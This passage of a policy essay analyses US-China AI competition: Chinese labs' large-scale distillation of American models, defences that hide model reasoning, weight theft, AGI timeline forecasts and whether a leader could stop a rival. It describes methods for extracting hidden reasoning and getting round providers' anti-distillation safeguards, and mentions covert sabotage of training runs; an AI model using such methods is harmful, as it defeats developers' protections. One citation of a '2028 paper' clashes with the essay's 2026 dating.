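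But the copier doesn't get the other model's weights, design or training systems, and still has to build a good model of its own to start from. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but cannot "steal" a whole model (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The White House conceded in an April memo that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Distilling on a useful scale also takes a minimum amount of compute, as Anthropic pointed out in its 2028 paper, and the copier still needs chips to run the model.

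### What the American companies reported

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities, according to the website Just Security. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude in these attempts, and MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

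In June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. The numbers in Anthropic's September report, which come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), were much higher:

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
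|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million, June and July |

These four companies account for about 190 million exchanges in the September report. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost three million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. That is an average of one exchange per account every 100 seconds around the clock, a pattern no group of human customers would produce.

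But the totals are a poor measure of how much anyone learned. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems, and Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Better detection may also explain part of the increase since February.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies were careless with some details. They state that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but neither American model had been released by then, and DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025.

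Beijing denies the accusations. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that they "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies. In *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) treats the timing as evidence of copying, arguing that a regular cycle of copying and releasing would produce a steady lag of a few months. A steady shortage of chips would produce the same lag, so the lag does little to show whether Chinese companies are copying.

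Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic has a motive to emphasize distillation because it supports the export controls. It argues that much of China's quick progress came from American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed. But some of the evidence comes from China. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that it had been doing so. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, his reason was that distillation "essentially merely replicates Claude's existing capabilities".

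### How many months copying is worth

The Institute for Progress started from the 13-month lag implied by a 16-fold gap in compute. It estimated that distillation shortens this lag by 6.5 months, based on the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI observes. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

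The close match is weaker support than it looks. In experiments like DeepSeek's, a small model learns from a much stronger one whose reasoning is fully visible. Moonshot has to learn from a rival that hides its reasoning, and its own model is already nearly as good. The estimate also depends on the ratio of 16. If the right ratio were 5, the lowest of the national comparisons, compute alone would predict a lag of about 7.5 months, leaving almost nothing for copying to explain. The observed lag is also uncertain. ChinaTalk would add about two months to it, because American companies often hold back their best models for a while before release. A true lag of nine months would leave only four months for copying to explain, although ChinaTalk itself suspects that drafting in all its forms is worth more than 6.5 months.

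Toner doubts that distillation is the main or only reason Chinese laboratories keep up. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls it "likely only a partial factor" and points to Chinese technical reports whose innovations American AI leaders recognise. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, describes one of these innovations. A language model computes how each piece of a text relates to all the others, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had found ways to simplify those calculations by a factor of about ten. On this view, American accusations make American laboratories look better and lead Washington to underestimate China's.

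Chinese research is plainly good, but American laboratories can use it too. ByteDance's experience is better evidence of how much copying helps. According to Hindustan Times, Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was making the company fall behind, and a company boss has little reason to exaggerate that. Copying therefore probably saves Chinese companies months, though 6.5 months is only a middle guess.

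### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, and on July 27 it let anyone download its weights. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed about as well as the best American models on sale, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by benchmark results, initially placed K3 third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

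A joint assessment by the American and British governments was less favorable, putting K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said in an interview (Froman and McGuire (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). This assessment and Moonshot's claim can both be roughly right, because Moonshot's claim is about general performance rather than cyber capabilities alone. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed K3 down to ninth place.

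On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, Chiacu reported for Reuters. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". According to Quartz (2026), he added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. The September advisory repeats the claim about Fable. McGuire also mentions that K3 often calls itself Claude and writes much like Fable. This suggests distillation, but any model trained on internet text will have picked up some of Claude's writing.

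Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) published *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*. China's Commerce Ministry responded instead, in a statement on the day Moonshot posted the weights. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told the broadcaster DW that K3 owed a great deal to the "talent, infrastructure and the resources" that went into it.

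The dates partly support Neaher. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only on June 9, five weeks before K3 appeared. K3 is so large that Moonshot must have done most of the work on it before then, so data from Fable could have improved only the last stages of training. Earlier Claude models may have helped with the rest. If Kratsios is right about Thailand, Moonshot also had some of the best chips in the world, which makes K3 a poor example of copying as a substitute for chips. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology just to stay six to eight months behind.

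### Hidden reasoning and blocked accounts

Copiers value a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it replies, more than its final answers. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of this reasoning, but in August 2026 they found that Chinese companies had a way to extract it, and they moved to block that method. Anthropic announced on October 12 that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times less of Claude's reasoning than before, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI reported that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had dropped from 54% to under 1%.

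These defences might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. The company now charges for some requests it blocks, so copiers pay for some failed attempts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further measures the American agencies recommend, including stricter identity checks and quietly sending suspects to a weaker model. Toner warns that measures like these can also hit honest customers. Anthropic puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

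Anthropic expects copiers to find ways around its defences, and ChinaTalk explains why they might. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects its coding ability less than its mathematical ability, because when Claude works on a customer's program, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, where the customer can see every step. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data.

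Even imperfect defences can push copiers towards older models. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because the protections were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

American companies could also keep their best models private. If they held each new model back for an extra six months, ChinaTalk argues, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to learn from. The gap between the two countries' best models might then grow even if the gap between their public models looked the same. A company that used AGI only internally would leave distillers nothing to query, but it would also earn no revenue from selling it.

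### Stealing the model itself

Someone who stole a model's weights would not need to query the model to copy its abilities. Toner notes that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, which is hard but possible to smuggle out, and that whoever has the file has all the model's abilities and can build on them. Methods are easier to take, because the key to a better training procedure may fit in a sentence.

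Thieves have already stolen information from AI companies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and copied details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. None of these thefts involved the weights of a leading model. Mahmood cites a report that people inside American laboratories believe governments regularly steal weights. That is hearsay, though a successful theft might never become public.

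Stealing the weights of an AGI model would be the most direct way for China to get around chip controls. China would not have to train the model and would need only enough chips to run it. It already has enough to run a great many copies of any model in use in 2026.

### Whether a copier can pass the leader

A model trained to copy others can beat them at particular tasks. If a computer can check the results, as it can with code, the model can keep practising after it has learned everything in the examples. It can also learn from several models at once, and the American agencies believe that Chinese companies try to take the best features of each. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) adds that Chinese laboratories keep whatever they gain this way, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

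Getting ahead and staying ahead is much harder than catching up. If China reached the frontier, it would have nothing better to copy and would have to make its own discoveries with far less compute than its rivals. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told the newspaper that AI that builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that copiers will lack. Zhang expected distillation to keep closing the gap but thought it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the leader that way, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng warned in 2024 that a China that only imitated would "forever be a follower". Soviet chipmakers also struggled to get ahead by copying.

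A follower can still reach AGI, however. If American companies sold access to AGI and copying still worked, Chinese laboratories could start training on its answers the same day and might have something close to it within a year. Chip controls alone could not prevent that. Washington would also have to stop American companies from selling that access, or use its lead of some months to keep China from reaching AGI.

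If the new defences hold, the lag should grow. The Institute for Progress's figures imply a rise from about seven months towards 13, well above the nine that Tom's Hardware suggests. Nobody can check either figure quickly, because a lag can grow by at most one month per month, even if Chinese progress stops completely. A six-month increase that began in October 2026 could not be complete before April 2027. By then it will be hard to tell what caused any increase, because Washington restricted rented chips less than six weeks after Anthropic announced its defences.

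## How the case depends on when AGI arrives

If AGI arrives by 2028, China will have to build it largely with chips it already has or can quickly get from abroad, because its own factories can't expand fast enough to matter. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, China will have had about twenty years to build its own chip supply. As of late 2026, forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, so the sixth premise, that AGI comes before China overcomes its chip shortage, is likely on some forecasts and almost certainly false on others.

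### The spread of forecasts

Some of the earliest forecast dates for AGI come from the AI Futures Project. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI, would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

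A larger panel expects AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert forecast for when was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047.

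These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. Including it puts the chance of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the chance would not reach 50% until the later 2050s.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a forecast in between. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In a 2025 interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel had introduced Erdil as expecting AGI in 2045 or later.

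The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar than the panel and still expects AI to clear it sooner, so definitions don't explain the disagreement. The survey's timing may explain some of it. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its experts expected the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on May 8, before it closed, METR put a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts might well give earlier dates now.

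But the early forecasts have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasts that can shift by three years in one report could shift back as easily.

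### Why the evidence does not settle the date

Lifland changed his forecast after METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. He and his colleagues extrapolated from this finding in several ways, using the trend in "research taste" (an AI's judgement about which experiments are worth running), the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, and staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Their dates for the superhuman researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates depend heavily on data from one company, so the different methods provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

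Outsiders can't check most of that data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign that a lack of algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the 11-week study.

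The speedup may also apply mainly to work that is easy to grade. METR measured it on well-specified tasks and, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, warned that messier work may not have sped up as much. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it hasn't. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the difference is growing.

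Anthropic's figures can support either an early or a late date for AGI. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that Claude worked fully autonomously on none of that work. Claude's share could rise quickly from here, or the remaining work could be harder to automate.

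Better access to the data would make AGI's arrival easier to predict, but the date would still be uncertain, because one year of faster progress could be a temporary spurt, a permanent doubling of speed, or the start of a continuing acceleration. The next two years should show which it is, but Washington has to decide before then which chips can be sold to China. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

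### AGI in 2028, 2035 or 2047

The table shows how well six of the premises hold if AGI arrives at each of three possible dates. It leaves out whether the first country to reach AGI could stop the second, which depends more on what AGI can do than on when it arrives.

| Premise | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI takes more compute than China can assemble | Doubtful for training, more likely for running many copies | Depends on Chinese factories | Unlikely |
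| The controls leak little | Uncertain, and very important | Uncertain, and less important | Hardly matters |
| Chinese-made chips do not fill the gap | True | Open | Probably false |
| Better algorithms do not fill the gap | True for a year or so after the first AGI | True for a year or two after | True for a year or two after |
| China cannot copy cheaply | Doubtful | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI comes before this changes | True | Open | Probably false |

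If AGI arrives in 2028, the chips China gets now matter a great deal. If Nvidia's chips keep doubling in speed about every 1.4 years, the best ones at the end of 2028 will be less than three times as fast as today's, so an H200 sold in 2026 will still be useful. Chinese factories will supply only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, if Epoch AI is right. In this scenario, the new limits on rented chips and the hunt for smugglers would have their greatest effect.

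An early date weakens the prevention claim in another way. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would be 25 times as large in two years. Kaplan gave 10^26 operations as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and 25 times that is 2.5 × 10^27. About 700,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of the chips already in China, could do this in 100 days. Vladimir Nesov's guess for a coming Anthropic model is 1.5 × 10^27, and the same growth from there would require more than ten million H100s, which China doesn't have. So a chip shortage could stop China from training AGI in 2028 only if AGI took a far larger run than the ones Kaplan described. A shortage would more easily stop China from running AGI on an American scale.

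If the trend continued, the best chips in 2035 would be nearly 90 times as fast as today's. An H200 bought in 2026 would be almost worthless for frontier work, so it would hardly matter how many China had smuggled in. The controls on chipmaking machines would matter far more. China might make its first chips with its own EUV machines by 2030, in which case it could be producing advanced chips in large numbers by 2035. But it might also still lack a viable machine in 2036.

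If AGI arrives in 2047, China would not need to have caught up with the best chipmakers. Even if its factories were ten years behind, it would have chips as good as the best of 2037. The US government would also have to keep the controls in place through five more presidential elections, and it changed direction several times in the first four years of the controls.

If AGI arrives late, the claim that export controls preserve America's lead holds up better than the claim that they keep China from reaching AGI at all. A late arrival would probably mean that progress had been slow, and when progress is slow, a given shortage of chips causes a longer delay. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, China could cut America's compute advantage to fivefold by 2047 and still reach AGI more than a year after the United States.

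The reason AGI came late would matter too. If it were late because it took an enormous amount of compute, the country with more chips and electricity would have the advantage for as long as it had more of both. If it were late because an idea was missing, someone in either country might find the idea, and researchers in the other could probably learn it within months.

The forecasts give very different odds for the sixth premise. Suppose the barrier lasts until 2035. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AGI arrives before 2028, so its chance of arrival before 2035 must be at least that high. The panel's experts give less than a 20% chance of arrival before 2035. The prevention claim also needs every other premise to hold, so someone who agrees with the panel has to give the claim less than a 20% chance, however good the rest of the argument is.

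### Policies that depend on the date

Jake Sullivan, who wanted the largest possible lead when he was national security adviser, has since co-written a guide to choosing a policy without knowing how AI will develop. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether it is hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate what others build. Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

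Sullivan and Feldman give explicit advice on export controls only for the four worlds in which China is racing:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
| AI levels off | Still valuable for slowing China, if they do not hinder American sales abroad | Little benefit, and possibly harm |

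The case for the strictest controls therefore depends on a particular answer to each of the three questions. At least one of those answers is in doubt, because Beijing's refusal of American chips suggests it is not racing to build AGI. Sullivan and Feldman expect China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached AGI first.

They also recognise that policy can change the answers, since tighter controls make catching up harder. They say less about how the answers change with time. A breakthrough that China could not match in 2028 for lack of chips might be easy to match in 2040. They recommend that an uncertain government choose policies that work in several scenarios or that it can reverse. Chip policy is hard to reverse in either direction, because Washington can't take back chips that companies have already sold to China or undo a Chinese industry that grew in response to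 a ban.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 26, 2026) uses the same framework to argue for looser controls. It draws on Chris Miller's account of the 2022 rules, in which the National Security Council concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how people in Washington then came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate. The Brookings commentary argued that these beliefs no longer fitted the evidence, because scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", models had become hard to tell apart, and Zhipu had built a good coding model entirely on Chinese chips. On this view, strict controls would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit.

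Events later in 2026 undermined that argument. That spring, the length of software tasks that AI could reliably complete doubled within weeks, and in September AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. Zhipu supposedly didn't need American chips, but it delayed releases when it lost access to some of them.

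Brookings was right about larger training runs, since METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speedup. But progress accelerated anyway, and the case for loosening export controls depended on a stall. Fast progress in 2026 doesn't show that superintelligence is imminent, though. Someone who thinks it is still twenty years away can accept all these results and favour selling the chips.

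### Ding's case for a longer view

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, distrusts the idea of a short window. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he writes that people in AI governance have been calling AGI two years away since at least 2017, and compares AGI to a basketball prospect who was "always two years away from being two years away". He cites Amodei, who said in January 2025 that the likely date was 2026 or 2027, and whose company published a paper about 2028 sixteen months later.

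The example is weaker than the general complaint. Amodei's original window runs until the end of 2027, so he has not missed it yet, and Anthropic's paper describes competition in 2028, which does not necessarily move the date. A long record of forecasts that were too early is a good reason to doubt the next one, but a repeated forecast can be wrong for years and then come true.

Ding's other argument does not depend on when anyone builds AGI. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, take decades to change how countries produce things and fight wars, because people have to reorganise their work around them. Ding found this pattern in more than ten such technologies. Electricity, for example, changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. As an early sign that AI is no different, Ding cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product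 without writing any code by hand. They had to redesign their jobs around supervising the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its poor work.

If Ding is right, national power depends on when a country puts AGI into wide use, not on when the first AGI is built. If an American company built AGI in 2028 but the United States took fifteen years to use it widely, China would have until 2043 to build its own chips and its own AGI before it felt the full effect. Ding argues that over a decade or more, the benefits of controls shrink, while two of their drawbacks become more important: they push China to develop advanced chips, and they encourage suppliers to arrange their business so that future American controls can't cover it.

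The best reply is that AI which does AI research needs to spread through only a few laboratories, not a whole economy. Those laboratories have already reorganised much of their work around it. By September, AI under human direction was doing at least large parts of more than 90% of Anthropic's research. Faster research could produce much better AI while most companies were still learning to use the previous version, and people might need to reorganise less to make the new version useful. Ding accepts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could make this technology different, but gives the possibility only a few sentences, which one commenter on the post called "an analytical mistake". Still, a laboratory can't redesign an army or a hospital by itself, so Ding may be right about the pace of change outside the laboratories even if AI research speeds up enormously.

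### How automated research could multiply a lead in compute

If AI does the research, the country with more chips also has more researchers, which could widen its lead considerably. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) Suppose American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and equally good human researchers in equal numbers. By the formula, the American laboratories would improve their algorithms about 3.5 times as fast (16^0.45). If AI replaced all the human researchers and each side ran as many AI researchers as its chips allowed, the Americans would also have 16 times as much labour, and would improve their algorithms 16 times as fast. The real difference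 would be smaller, because Chinese laboratories read and copy American work.

Anthropic's speedup may already have depended on chips in this way. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. Tadepalli argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's own share below half. METR had ruled out growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a Chinese lab would gain much less from the same AI assistants without the extra chips.

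If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows quickly. Suppose China is seven months behind and the pace of American progress doubles while China's stays the same. After a year, the Americans will have made 24 months of progress at the old speed and the Chinese 12, so the gap will have grown from seven months of work to 19. Researchers usually measure the lag by how long ago American models were at China's present level. By that measure it would be only nine and a half months, half the time China would need at its unchanged pace to reach the current American level.

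*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible shortages that could stop this process, including shortages of human labour, of data, and of compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. Human labour becomes a limit if AI can do most research tasks but not all. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI became.

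Good ideas may also become harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. If that cost rises faster than AI improves, each round of self-improvement will be smaller than the last, and the leader will slow down while its followers use what it has already found.

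*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) leaves open whether AI labour can replace large experiments. If it can't, a shortage of compute will slow progress for everyone, but the country with more chips will still run more experiments. Erdil doubts that AI can improve itself explosively with a fixed supply of compute, which is a reason to expect AGI later but also to think that chips matter. People who expect an explosion from software alone expect AGI soon, but their view implies that reaching it will take less new hardware.

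The United States could also lose its lead through theft or by slowing down. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. They want American companies to pause before building such a model, and Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. If only the Americans slowed down, they would use up the lead that the controls had helped them gain. If China had to slow down too, the United States would need its agreement. Patel concludes from the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need such a treaty. An early date for AGI is therefore the best argument for strict chip controls, but it also makes any harm they do to relations with Beijing more serious.

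## Whether being first would stop China from being second

If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, it probably could not keep China from getting there afterwards. To do so, it would have to use its lead to gain a kind of power it has never had over a nuclear-armed rival, and then keep using that power for as long as China kept trying. The seventh premise, that the first country to reach AGI can stop the second from reaching it, is therefore one of the weakest parts of the prevention claim.

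### Why a growing lead is not enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let the leader dominate the world. Keeping China from also reaching artificial general intelligence would take a smaller lead, since the leader has to stop only one country from doing one thing. But the leader must also be willing to stop China, and to keep doing so for decades.

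American officials tend to talk as if coming first would be decisive. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The White House's AI plan, quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, promises "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. Neither statement explains how the winner would keep the loser from catching up. Anthropic expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, goes further, arguing that no single threshold in AI gives anyone a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one.

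A leader might try to keep a rival from AGI by threatening it, sabotaging its projects, pulling further ahead, or reaching an agreement with it.

An American lead would not by itself stop China from reaching AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country whose AI did research entirely without people might leap to superintelligence and leave its rivals far behind. But suppose China is on course to reach AGI 13 months after the United States. Even if American progress became ten times faster once the United States had AGI, China would still get there 13 months later, because its own speed would not have changed. The United States would have much better AI by then, but this would help it stop China only if it used that AI to threaten, sabotage or bargain.

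In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps rather than a sudden leap, and to arrive in some fields long before others. Even a brilliant AI's discoveries would need testing, and factories would have to make whatever it designed. The recent speedup at Anthropic is evidence against such gradual progress, but it doesn't speed up manufacturing.

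### Threatening a nuclear power

The United States could force China to give up AGI only if it could seriously harm China without suffering similar harm in return. The obstacle is China's "second strike", its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

A large lead in AI might weaken nuclear deterrence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) points out that military planners have long considered a "counterforce" attack, which would use nuclear weapons to cripple the enemy's own. Better AI might help the attacker find mobile missiles and submarines, or shoot down missiles that survived the attack.

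The attack would have to work almost perfectly, though. China has roughly 600 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95% of them and missile defences stopped half of the rest, 15 would still get through. An American president would need to be nearly certain of a better result from a system that nobody had tried in a war. China would also have time to respond. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival could steal the leader's model or strengthen its nuclear deterrent.

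Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with sole access to superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can rule that out. But to use this against China, the United States would have to get from AGI to superintelligence, design the new weapons, build them in large numbers and decide to use them, all before China reached AGI.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

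The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The American monopoly lasted about four years, twice as long as the longest AI lead Anthropic hopes for.

The United States even tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting uranium. In 1944 it and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's supply. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because it seemed to have little good ore. The Soviet Union found ore in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and its first bomb closely copied an American design that spies had obtained. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

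In 1946 the American government also tried to reach an agreement, offering to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union refused. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten war to force the Soviets to accept. But the United States had only about nine bombs that summer, and the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten Western Europe.

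China's bomb is a harder case for premise 7, because the United States was far stronger by then. It had about 30,000 nuclear weapons when China had none. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites and raised the idea of joint action with Moscow. They decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964, 19 years after the first American test.

RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion article, uses the nuclear bomb as a model for winning in AI and argues that America won the Cold War by continuing to make better bombs than the Soviets. Even if America did win by staying ahead for forty years, it did not keep the Soviets from getting the bomb.

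AGI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways, some of which favour the leader. Unlike a bomb, which can't design a better bomb, AGI could speed up AI research. AI might also be able to break into a rival's data centres quietly, whereas destroying the Soviet project would have meant starting a war. And a second country's AGI might matter little if the first country's AI were much better by then, but even a crude Soviet bomb could destroy a city.

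Other differences favour the follower. A spy can copy a model's weights, whereas Soviet spies could bring home only designs for reactors that Soviet workers still had to build. China already has nuclear weapons, and it can hurt the American economy. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Xi Jinping used China's control of rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones, to make Trump retreat from tariffs of over 100%. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

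The leader's advantages mostly depend on what AGI might be able to do, while China already has warheads and rare earths. The comparison with the atomic bomb therefore probably makes premise 7 look more plausible than it is, even though the US monopoly on the bomb failed.

### Sabotage by the leader, or against it

A rival might also attack the leader to stop it from reaching AGI. Hendrycks made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that no rival would trust its promises not to. If the country lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, first by covertly interfering with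 training and, if that failed, by physically destroying data centres.

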